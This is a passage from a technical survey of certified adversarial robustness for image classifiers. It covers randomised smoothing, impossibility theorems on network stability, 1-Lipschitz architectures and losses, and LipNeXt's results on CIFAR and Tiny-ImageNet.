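| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost 0% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost 0% | 1.4% |

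Even these figures overstate the effect of random noise, because they count an image if just one of 2,000 random changes to it fools the network. One picture of a cat was counted although only 83 of the changes succeeded.

As the theory predicts, random noise was least effective on ImageNet, where the pictures have the most dimensions. But the flat-boundary formula greatly underestimates how often random noise succeeds against real networks. For changes ten times as long on CIFAR-10, it gives at most a 0.02% chance of a success in 2,000 attempts, compared with the 40.6% observed. Either the boundaries curve towards the pictures, or the search along a single direction missed closer points on the boundary.

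Adding noise during training helped little. Sutton and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with random changes of up to 1 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over nine pairs of classes, average test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 84.1%, while the share of pictures that a directed change could make the network misclassify stayed at 90%. The average length of the shortest successful change rose only from 0.91 to 1.01. Their search allowed changes of up to length 5, so the 90% figure could miss some improvement against smaller changes, but the small rise in average length suggests there wasn't much.

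### Averaging the prediction

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input at prediction time as well as during training. It can use any base classifier. It makes many noisy copies of the input by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier chooses most often for these copies.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for this method. Let pA be the probability that the base classifier returns the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed decision cannot change under any disturbance with a Euclidean length below

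R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable is below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula holds for any base classifier, even one that is arbitrarily steep or jumps from one class to another. This is because the share of a picture's noisy copies that the base classifier labels as a cat changes little between neighbouring pictures. Their noisy copies form two clouds that largely overlap, and the base classifier's labels in the overlap affect both shares almost equally. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that the share, as a function of the picture, has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π)/σ, which is about 1.6 when σ = 0.5.

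In the example, the winner leads by 0.8. The winner's share can fall and the runner-up's can rise by at most 1.6 each per unit of distance, so the lead lasts for a distance of at least 0.8/3.2 = 0.25. The larger radius of 0.64 comes from finding the base classifier that would lose its share fastest. Among all classifiers with the same share at a given picture, this is one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the disturbance. Its share is Φ(t/σ) at distance t from the boundary, so Φ⁻¹ of the share is t/σ, which changes by 1/σ per unit of distance. For every other classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the share changes at most that fast. A disturbance of length r can therefore lower Φ⁻¹(pA) and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most r/σ each. The two cannot meet until 2r/σ equals their original difference, which gives R.

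Because of this limit on slope, the smoothed classifier cannot confidently reproduce conflicting labels on nearby inputs. For example, if two inputs 0.1 apart have opposite labels and σ = 0.5, the vote shares at the two inputs differ by at most 0.16, so the smoothed classifier can match both labels only if the votes are nearly tied.

Sutton and colleagues argue that defences based on random sampling need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. This is true when searching for misclassified copies using noise of a fixed length. In smoothing, however, the noise per pixel stays fixed, so its total length grows with the dimension. At σ = 0.5, it moves a CIFAR-10 picture by about 28. If a flat boundary lies 0.5 away, the noise perpendicular to the boundary has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 16% of the copies cross it in any number of dimensions. With two classes, pA is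 then 0.84 and the certified radius is 0.5, which equals the true distance to the boundary.

### From samples to a certificate

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit for pA that is wrong with probability at most α, which they set to 0.001.
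4. If the limit is above ½, return the class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.63, close to the exact 0.64. If 900 of 1,000 agree, it is about 0.55. Because the method relies on sampling, it can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 copies agree. Ten times as many samples raise this limit only to about 4.35σ.

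Certifying one picture on 2019 hardware took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. Predicting without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies, but the method then abstained on 12% of the pictures. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can also force abstentions, even within the certified radius, by moving a picture to a point where two classes receive nearly equal votes.

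The guarantee is also probabilistic. At α = 0.001, certificates for 10,000 pictures may include ten wrong ones on average. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security requires an absolute guarantee, and that reducing the risk takes many more samples. But when Cohen and colleagues varied α, certified accuracy changed little. In the example with 90,000 votes, lowering α to one in a million reduces the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Computing time is therefore the more serious objection, since a network with a known low Lipschitz constant needs only one evaluation per certificate.

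More noise gives larger certified radii but destroys detail in the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the pictures at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3 with σ = 1. Ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% between the two settings. At σ = 0.25, the noise moves an ImageNet picture by a distance of about 97, far more than the certified radius of 0.5. Higher-resolution pictures tolerate more noise per pixel, because neighbouring pixels show much the same thing.

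### Better base classifiers

A network trained only on clean pictures may fail on noisy ones, which leaves pA too low for a useful certificate. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier with the same noise that smoothing adds later. Training with noise gives little protection by itself, but here it makes the base classifier accurate on the noisy copies it classifies for the vote.

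Salman and colleagues went further and trained on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier. They averaged the network's output over several noisy copies of each input and searched for the change to the input that most reduced the average probability of the correct class. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates.

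Another approach removes the noise before classification. Diffusion models, which generate images from noise step by step, are also good denoisers. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that a single denoising step followed by an existing classifier works well, even though neither model was trained for this purpose. The denoiser and the classifier together act as the base classifier, so the proof still applies.

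The noise still has a cost. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the ImageNet classifier used in this work is 88.6% accurate on clean pictures. With a denoiser and σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier is correct on 74.4%, as Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) report in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. Their ImageNet results, with 10,000 noisy copies per picture, show how the choice of σ affects certified accuracy:

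| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Denoiser, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| σ chosen for each picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The first row drops to zero because 10,000 samples can certify at most about 3.2σ, or 1.6 when σ is 0.5.

Sun and colleagues' method, in the last row, uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each picture. They proved that the certificate remains valid as long as σ is constant throughout the certified region, and checked the proof by computer. The second classifier's certificate guarantees that σ stays constant within some radius, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their probabilities of error add. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per picture instead of 14.1. The method certifies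 some pictures at every radius in the table, but a fixed σ of 0.5 does better at radii up to 1.5, and a fixed σ of 1.0 does better at 2.0.

Denoisers don't always beat the older approach. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 63% at a radius of 0.5 and 40% at a radius of 1, using additional training data. Sun and colleagues tested the denoiser without further training and got 57.0% and 28.6%, even with the best σ for each radius. One reason is that a diffusion model misestimates how much noise a picture contains, so its output differs from the pictures the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to withstand these errors, and reports the best certified accuracy up to then for Euclidean distance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

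*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that reduces the computing time nearly tenfold. The method replaces the network near each picture with a linear model, so that the effect of the noise can be calculated by formula. Its reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method tested. These radii measure the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so they aren't comparable with the Euclidean results above. Unlike the sampling method of Cohen and colleagues, the calculation relies on an approximation of the network.

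Smoothing can also protect against errors in the training data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the proof to other kinds of noise and applies it to the training labels. The function being smoothed takes all the training labels as input and returns the trained classifier's prediction for a given picture. Averaging over random label flips gives a certificate that the prediction would stay the same if an attacker had changed up to a stated number of labels.

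## Theorems that say training cannot guarantee stability

Randomised smoothing gives a stability guarantee by averaging many predictions, but a network made stable by training alone would need less computation. In *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025) proved that for some classification problems, every ReLU network of a given fixed size is either inaccurate or unstable, however it is trained. Larger networks can be both accurate and stable on these problems. The labels are all correct, so noise does not explain the result.

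### Labels that a small network can only read from a hint

Each input in these problems has at least two coordinates, but its true label depends only on the first. The inputs form a sequence along which the first coordinate approaches zero and the labels alternate. The second coordinate is a hint. It is 0 for inputs with the label 0 and a tiny number δ for inputs with the label 1. With δ = 0.001, one such sequence begins as follows:

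| Input | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.222 | 0.001 | 1 |

The first coordinate of input k is 1/(k + ½). A network can classify the whole sequence, including unseen inputs, by multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000. But lowering that coordinate by 0.001 changes every output of 1 to 0 without changing the true labels.

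A stable network has to rely on the first coordinate, which takes many linear pieces. With the second coordinate fixed at 0, the output of a network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units has at most 11 linear pieces. Each piece crosses the threshold of ½ at most once, so the decision switches at most 11 times. Classifying the first 13 inputs correctly takes 12 switches, so the network misclassifies at least one of them when the second coordinate is 0. If that input is odd-numbered, its second coordinate is already 0 in the data, so the network is inaccurate. If it is even-numbered, the network misclassifies a real input after a shift of 0.001, so it is unstable.

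This argument covers every setting of the weights, so adversarial training or a different penalty makes no difference, but adding units does. Four ReLU units can form a flat-topped bump, so 24 units can place one bump around each of the six inputs labeled 1. The resulting network does not use the hint, and it classifies all 13 inputs correctly, even after changes of up to 0.002 in any coordinate.

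### The general theorem

For deeper networks, the number of linear pieces along a line is at most P, the product of (units + 1) over the hidden layers. The training and test examples are random draws from the sequence, with inputs further along it less likely. Choose an attack size ε, a number of examples q and a failure probability p. If the two sets together contain at least

C · max(p⁻³, (qP)^(3/2))

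examples, where C is a constant, the following holds with probability above 1 − p:

- Some network of the chosen size classifies all the training and test examples correctly.
- For every network of that size, there is a single change smaller than ε that makes the output wrong by at least ½ on at least q examples.
- A network of a different size classifies all the examples correctly and tolerates any change of up to (Cn)⁻⁴ in each coordinate, where n is the size of the larger set divided by p.

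Collecting more data makes the problem worse for a fixed network, because a larger sample reaches further along the sequence and contains more alternations.

The numbers in the proof are far from those used in practice. The proof requires C to be about 4 million, so for two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the theorem needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ examples. The change that the stable network provably tolerates is below 10⁻⁵¹. The 13-input example avoids these extremes, but its labels still alternate in a way not known to occur in any ordinary dataset. The theorem covers uncountably many problems, but they differ only in the scale and position of the sequence and the size of the hint.

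Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić conclude that stable networks exist but that current methods don't find them. In their construction, the methods fail because they search only networks of a fixed size, none of which is stable. The theorem therefore limits what a network of a given size can represent, and enlarging the network along with the dataset can avoid that limit. They likewise describe variable size as necessary for stability. In the abstract of a 2021 preprint, they made the claim for neural networks in general, but they restricted it to ReLU networks in the published version.

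Their second theorem concerns programs that can read the inputs to any finite number of digits but never exactly. If δ is 0 and the network has too few pieces, it must miss some label by at least ½. If δ is positive, however small, a network of the same size can fit every label. A program must stop reading after finitely many digits, and it may then be unable to determine whether δ is 0. Therefore no program, even one that makes random choices, can find a nearly optimal network for every training set with a probability above ½. However, the network that the program misses is the one that uses the hint, and its slope grows without limit as δ shrinks, so it would be unsuitable for anyone who wants a stable network.

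### Two networks that the loss cannot tell apart

In *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) removed the dependence on size. In their theorem, a stable network and an unstable one have the same architecture and both fit all the data.

A one-dimensional version has only two possible inputs, x = 1 with the label 1 and x = 2 with the label 0. The network computes the score −ReLU(x − b) and answers 1 if the score is at least 0, which happens when x ≤ b. It classifies both inputs correctly with either b = 1 or b = 1.5. With b = 1, raising the first input from 1 to 1.0001 changes the answer, while with b = 1.5, no change smaller than 0.5 affects either answer. A loss that compares the answers with the labels is zero for both networks, however many examples the dataset contains.

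Regularisation doesn't help here. The weight on x is the same in both networks, so a penalty on weights is the same for both, and a penalty that includes the bias is slightly smaller for the unstable network. Replacing the score with −ReLU(0.001(x − b)) lowers the slope to 0.001 and brings the two biases within 0.0005 of each other without changing any answer.

In n dimensions, the inputs with label 1 are the corners of a cube, and the others lie further out. The unstable network assigns label 1 to exactly the points in this cube, while the stable network uses a slightly larger cube. A small random change to a corner keeps it in the smaller cube only if the change points inwards along all n coordinates, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. In ten dimensions, 99.9% of such changes alter the unstable network's output. About half of all inputs are corners, so with 99% probability, at least 450 inputs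 in a sample of 1,000 are unstable.

This high rate also makes the problem easy to detect. Random noise usually doesn't reveal adversarial examples for ordinary image classifiers, but testing a few noisy copies of each input would expose this instability. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues name adversarial training and data augmentation as possible remedies, and warn that checking every point around every input can take too much computing in high dimensions. Their theorem proves that both the stable and unstable solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training tends to find the unstable one.

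The theorem also covers inputs not yet collected. If the distribution has one corner slightly further out than the rest, a network can be stable on all the available data and unstable at that corner. In 20 dimensions, the corner has a probability of about 1 in 2 million, and a sample of 50,000 has a 98% chance of missing it. Certificates for collected inputs therefore don't cover every future input. But such a failure is rare, so a statistical limit on how often it happens remains possible.

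### Which solution training finds

Real training usually uses the scores before the threshold, which contain more information than the answers. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied gradient descent on a network with two ReLU units and just two training examples, at −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most stable boundary is at 0. They proved that once the network classifies both examples correctly, gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln t after t steps. Halving this distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. Progress is this slow because the loss becomes so flat that the weights grow only logarithmically, and the boundary's distance from 0 is roughly a constant divided by their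 size.

When inputs fall into many clusters, training can settle on the less stable solution. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proved this for well-separated Gaussian clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular, which are much less contrived than an alternating sequence. The result covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the training loss is low enough, the weights approach a solution that is accurate on new inputs, but adding the same small change can fool it on nearly all of them. This happens at any network width, although a much more robust two-layer network exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion about the training examples.

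The trained network reacts to all the clusters at once. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes this as each unit tending to learn a weighted average of useful features. Suppose there are 100 clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, 50 for each class. The score is the total overlap with the first class's centres minus the total overlap with the second's, with negative totals counted as zero. At a centre of the first class, the totals are 1 and 0. Moving the input by 0.01 along each of the 100 directions, away from the first class and towards the second, makes both totals 0.5, though the whole change has a length of only 0.1. A classifier with a separate unit for each cluster can tolerate changes of length up to about 0.71.

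A different activation function may avoid this outcome. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) used a polynomial version of ReLU that responds weakly unless an input points in nearly the same direction as the unit's weights. They proved that a classifier with one such unit per cluster is robust. Their claim that training finds this classifier is partly a conjecture, but their experiments support it. On real datasets, shallow networks with the new activation were much more robust than those with ReLU.

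### Are kinks failures?

*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) makes the far broader claim that any useful universal approximator has failures almost everywhere, and that reliable control is therefore impossible. A universal approximator is a family of functions, such as all ReLU networks, that can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region, and a failure is a place where a small input change has a large effect.

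For ReLU networks, Yao counts kinks, the places where a unit switches on or off. Yao treats each kink as a failure and estimates how much of the input space lies near one. For 100 units, two input dimensions and changes of 0.01, the estimate is 43%. In another example, the formula for the largest safe network gives a size of about 0.00003, so even a single unit would be unsafe.

At a kink, a network's slope changes but its output doesn't jump, so a network can have many kinks and still be stable. For example, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 200 units can compute the distance from x to the nearest multiple of 0.01, for x between 0 and 1. Its slope is 1 or −1 between kinks, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and changing the input by 0.01 never changes the output by more than 0.01. But it has 199 kinks, and every input lies within 0.005 of one, so counting kinks would wrongly label the whole range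 unsafe. In the 13-input problem, ten units are too few for stability and 24 are enough, so the extra kinks make stability possible.

Yao extends the argument to smooth networks using a theorem by Hassler Whitney, which Yao takes to prove that almost every smooth function has singularities everywhere. The theorem describes typical smooth maps from the plane to the plane. Their singularities are folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points, so they don't fill the plane. At a fold, the map is flat in one direction and need not be steep in the other.

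A family of functions that can approximate very steep functions also contains smooth ones, so what the family can approximate doesn't determine how steep any one member is. A task may need only the smooth ones. Yao takes adversarial examples as evidence that real tasks require steep functions, but the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured between classes in CIFAR-10 allow an accurate classifier whose scores have a slope of at most 9.4. Any classifier that uses more than one class still has a decision boundary, where tiny changes to the input can switch its answer. How often this matters depends on how many real inputs lie near the boundary, which a count of kinks doesn't measure.

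### What a limit on slope can still do

The two impossibility theorems show that minimising the loss at a fixed size cannot be guaranteed to give an accurate and stable network for every problem. One can still prove that a particular trained network is stable at particular inputs, and a limit on its slope makes such proofs easy.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant changes very little by itself, since rescaling the scores can meet the limit without changing any decision. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels. But in a two-class problem where the sign of the score decides the class, the size of a 1-Lipschitz network's score is a certified radius. For the network that reads the hint, the score can be the second coordinate minus 0.0005. Every input then has a certified radius of 0.0005,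 so the weakness is visible in the score.

A loss that includes a margin can then distinguish between solutions that previously looked the same. In the two-point example, if the score must be at least 0.5 at x = 1 and at most −0.5 at x = 2, the only possible function between these points with a slope no steeper than 1 is 1.5 − x. This puts the boundary at 1.5, the most stable position.

Larger margins can reduce accuracy. In the 13-input problem, a ten-unit network that has to withstand changes of 0.001 must misclassify at least one input, whatever its slope. Béthune and colleagues proved that maximising the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified inputs, can produce a classifier hardly better than chance even when the classes don't overlap. With a well-tuned loss, their small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images. They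 attribute part of such networks' poor reputation to default loss settings that put too little weight on accuracy for a network that cannot freely enlarge its scores.

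## Networks built so that they cannot be steep

The layers of a 1-Lipschitz network keep its slope at or below 1 whatever data it trains on, so one evaluation gives both a decision and its certified radius. It is hard to meet this limit without making the network far flatter than necessary, and a flat network has small margins and therefore small certified radii.

### From dividing matrices to rotating them

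Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, estimated by the power method. The matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) becomes A/3, which keeps the length of (1, 1) but shrinks (1, −1) to a third of its length. Ten such layers in a row shrink (1, −1) by a factor of about 59,000. The network meets the limit on steepness, but if two classes differ mainly in that direction, it gives them almost identical scores.

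An orthogonal matrix changes no vector's length, so a stack of them loses nothing and its product bound is exact. An ordinary training step would destroy this property. Many designs therefore train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal matrix W whenever the network runs. One such conversion is the Cayley transform. In the form that Luo and colleagues give, it subtracts the transpose of θ to get B = θ − θᵀ and then computes

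W = (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹.

Let θ have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Then B has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The first factor has the rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the inverse has the rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). Their product W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Every θ gives a valid W, so training can change θ freely. However, the transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that reverses any vector. In the plane, this excludes half turns and mirror reflections.

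Björck's method repeatedly replaces W by 1.5W − 0.5WWᵀW, which changes each stretch factor s of the matrix to 1.5s − 0.5s³. The factors of A/3 are 1 and 1/3. The 1 stays the same, while the 1/3 rises to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.999 in five steps. Spectral normalisation comes first because the method works only when the stretch factors are not too large.

Image networks mostly use convolutions. A convolution written as a matrix is enormous, so making it orthogonal directly takes too much computation. A Fourier transform splits it into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley transform can then be applied to each one separately. Other methods assemble the kernel, the sliding grid of weights, from small orthogonal pieces. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) report that the orthogonal convolutions in their software library, *Orthogonium*, take at most 13% longer than ordinary convolutions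 on ImageNet. The library's tests also showed that one published activation function had a Lipschitz constant of √2 instead of 1.

Many modern networks use residual layers, which add their input to their output. If g is 1-Lipschitz, x + g(x) can still have a constant of 2. Averaging x and g(x) solves this, and so does the CPL layer,

x − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b).

The layer's Jacobian is I − (2/‖θ‖²) θᵀDθ, where D keeps the active units and removes the others. The matrix θᵀDθ is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖θ‖², so the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. For a single input with θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

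### Activations that keep the slope

ReLU discards the part of a change that reaches a unit that is off. If the change is (0.3, 0.4), the first unit is on and the second is off, the length of the change falls from 0.5 to 0.3. A network with limited steepness cannot make up for this with larger weights.

A ReLU network with one hidden layer and weight matrices of spectral norm at most 1 cannot represent |x|, even though the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1. The largest multiple of |x| it can represent is |x|/2. To produce |x|/2, the first layer sends x to (x, −x)/√2, which has the same length as x. Only one of the two ReLU units is on at a time, and the second layer adds their outputs and divides by √2. No larger multiple is possible because the slope of s|x| jumps by 2s at zero, and the two matrices can produce a total jump of at most 1.

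GroupSort replaces ReLU with an operation that splits the numbers into small groups and sorts each group from largest to smallest. In the version for pairs, (3, 5) becomes (5, 3). Reordering the numbers preserves the length of a small change to them. In the example, the sorted pair is (|x|, −|x|)/√2. Subtracting its second entry from its first and dividing by √2 gives exactly |x|.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that GroupSort networks with suitably limited weights can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired on a bounded region. The proof uses maxima and minima, which sorting provides. For any two points, some network in the family matches the target function at both, because the target changes no faster than the limit allows. If one point is fixed and the second ranges over a finite grid, the maximum of the matching networks is nowhere much below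 the target and equals it at the fixed point. The minimum of several such maxima, each with a different fixed point, is then close to the target everywhere.

According to Brau and colleagues, this theorem measures distance by the largest change in any entry, and it doesn't carry over directly to the Euclidean distance that most certificates use. In 2025, Murari and colleagues proved that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can do the same with ReLU, as the −|x| example suggests. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for functions with several outputs.

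Classification requires less, because only the decision has to be right. Béthune and colleagues proved that any two closed regions that don't touch can be separated by a 1-Lipschitz function. One such function is the distance to the decision boundary, with a minus sign on one side. Among the most accurate classifiers, it also gives the largest certificates, each equal to the true distance to the boundary. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce this function for a Koch snowflake, a curve with very fine corners, which shows that a slope limit doesn't force the boundary itself to be smooth.

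### Losses that create margin

A 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of √2·ε to certify a decision at a distance of ε. At the usual benchmark distance of 36/255, or 0.141, the required margin is 0.2. If the correct class leads by 0.15, the decision is right but has no certificate at this distance.

Offset cross-entropy subtracts the required margin of 0.2 from the correct class's score during training. A correct class that led by 0.15 then trails by 0.05, and the loss penalizes the picture much as it would a misclassified one. GloRo instead adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's score plus 0.2. The network abstains when this class has the highest score, so ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes trains the network to make certified decisions. EMMA, a refinement, adapts the offset to whichever rival class is close.

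These losses can keep enlarging margins that are already large enough. In a network with a slope limit, this can leave less margin for other pictures, because raising the score at one picture restricts the scores at its neighbours. Logit annealing reduces the effect of the loss on pictures whose margins are well above the target, which leaves more margin for the others.

Training also depends on the scale of the scores, which Béthune and colleagues adjust by multiplying the score by a number τ before applying cross-entropy. In a two-class problem with score f and label y = ±1, an example influences training in proportion to 1/(1 + exp(τyf)). With τ = 1, a correct score of 0.2 gives 0.45 and an equally large wrong score gives 0.55, so correct and incorrect examples have similar influence. With τ = 50, the values are 0.00005 and 0.99995, so nearly all the influence comes from the mistakes.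 Raising τ therefore shifts training from favouring large average margins to favouring accuracy.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with different settings of one number in the loss. One setting gave 93.2% accuracy but 0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, while another gave 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy at the same radius. No setting they tried did well on both measures.

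### Wrong labels under a slope limit

The random-label experiment by Béthune and colleagues showed that limiting a network's slope doesn't by itself prevent memorisation. A loss that requires a margin can prevent it, but only if other examples are close enough.

Suppose the correct label is −1 everywhere, but one example is mislabelled +1, and two correctly labelled examples lie at distance r from it. The network's slope is at most 1, and its loss is max(0, m − yf), with margin m. If the score f starts at −m everywhere, raising it at the mislabelled example by up to r lowers the loss there without adding any at the neighbours, because the function can return to −m by the time it reaches them. Beyond r, each further unit lowers the loss at the mislabelled example by 1 but raises it by 1 at each neighbour. The best score at the mislabelled example is therefore −m + r, so the network predicts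 the correct label there if r is less than m and memorises the wrong one if r is greater than m.

On CIFAR-10, r is far greater than m. Prach and Lampert estimate that the dataset would need at least 10³¹ pictures for a new picture to have a neighbour at a distance of about 1, whereas certification at 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2. This is consistent with their experiments, in which a 1-Lipschitz network had certificates for nearly all the training pictures even at a distance of 1 but did much worse on test pictures. A training picture with a wrong label can therefore receive a large certificate for that label.

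Lowering τ discourages memorisation, but it can also make the network ignore correctly labelled examples. Béthune and colleagues tested this on two classes, each with 90% of its examples in a large cluster and 10% in a small one. With low τ, the network ignored the small clusters as if they were noise.

### How LipNeXt works

Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks stopped improving at modest sizes. The 2026 paper *LipNeXt*, by Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon University, presents a design that reaches two billion parameters.

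LipNeXt trains the orthogonal matrices directly rather than computing them from an unrestricted θ. Each step multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation, so the result is still orthogonal. The rotation is the exponential of a matrix Δ that equals minus its own transpose. Computing the exponential exactly takes a lot of computation, but large networks need small steps, so the first three terms of its series, I + Δ + ½Δ², are a close approximation. For a rotation in the plane by 0.03 radians, this approximation makes vectors too long by about one part in ten million. Ten thousand such errors in the same direction would add up to 0.1%, so LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one once per pass through the data. Leaving this out lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%.

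LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Its designers looked for kernels that act on one channel, meaning one layer of numbers across the picture, and preserve all lengths. They concluded that such a kernel can have only a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so all it can do is shift the picture. A short argument in one dimension shows why. To preserve lengths, a kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If its first and last non-zero entries are p and q, a copy shifted by the whole distance between them overlaps at one place only, and the product there is pq, which isn't zero. (The theorem as stated is slightly too broad. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves lengths too. This cannot happen when the picture is at least twice as wide as the kernel.)

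Each block of the network therefore works as follows:

1. Add a learned number for each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart. Adding a constant doesn't affect the slope.
2. Mix the channels with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift a quarter of the channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge.
4. Undo R, then apply a second orthogonal matrix M.
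5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged.

The absolute value can replace sorting pairs. For the pair (3, 5), the difference is −2 and the sum is 8. Making the difference positive and recombining it with the sum gives (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and (8 − 2)/2 = 3, which is the sorted pair. Without the shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel reduced accuracy to 79.0%.

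Almost all the parameters are in R and M. With 32 blocks and 4,096 channels, they hold 2 × 32 × 4,096² numbers, or about 1.07 billion.

### Clean and certified accuracy

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, all trained without generated images. Cayley uses the transform described above. AOL rescales each matrix to keep its spectral norm at or below 1, SLL is a residual layer similar to CPL, and BRONet builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections. Accuracies are percentages of test images.

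| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| | AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| | SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
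| CIFAR-100 | Cayley | 21M | 43.3 | 29.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| | SLL | 236M | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 |
| | BRONet | 68M | 54.3 | 40.2 | 29.1 | 20.3 |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3 | 41.3 | 30.5 | 21.8 |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4 | 44.1 | 31.9 | 22.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 1.1B | 32.1 | 23.2 | 16.8 | 12.0 |
| | BRONet | 75M | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5 | 32.0 | 21.8 | 15.2 |
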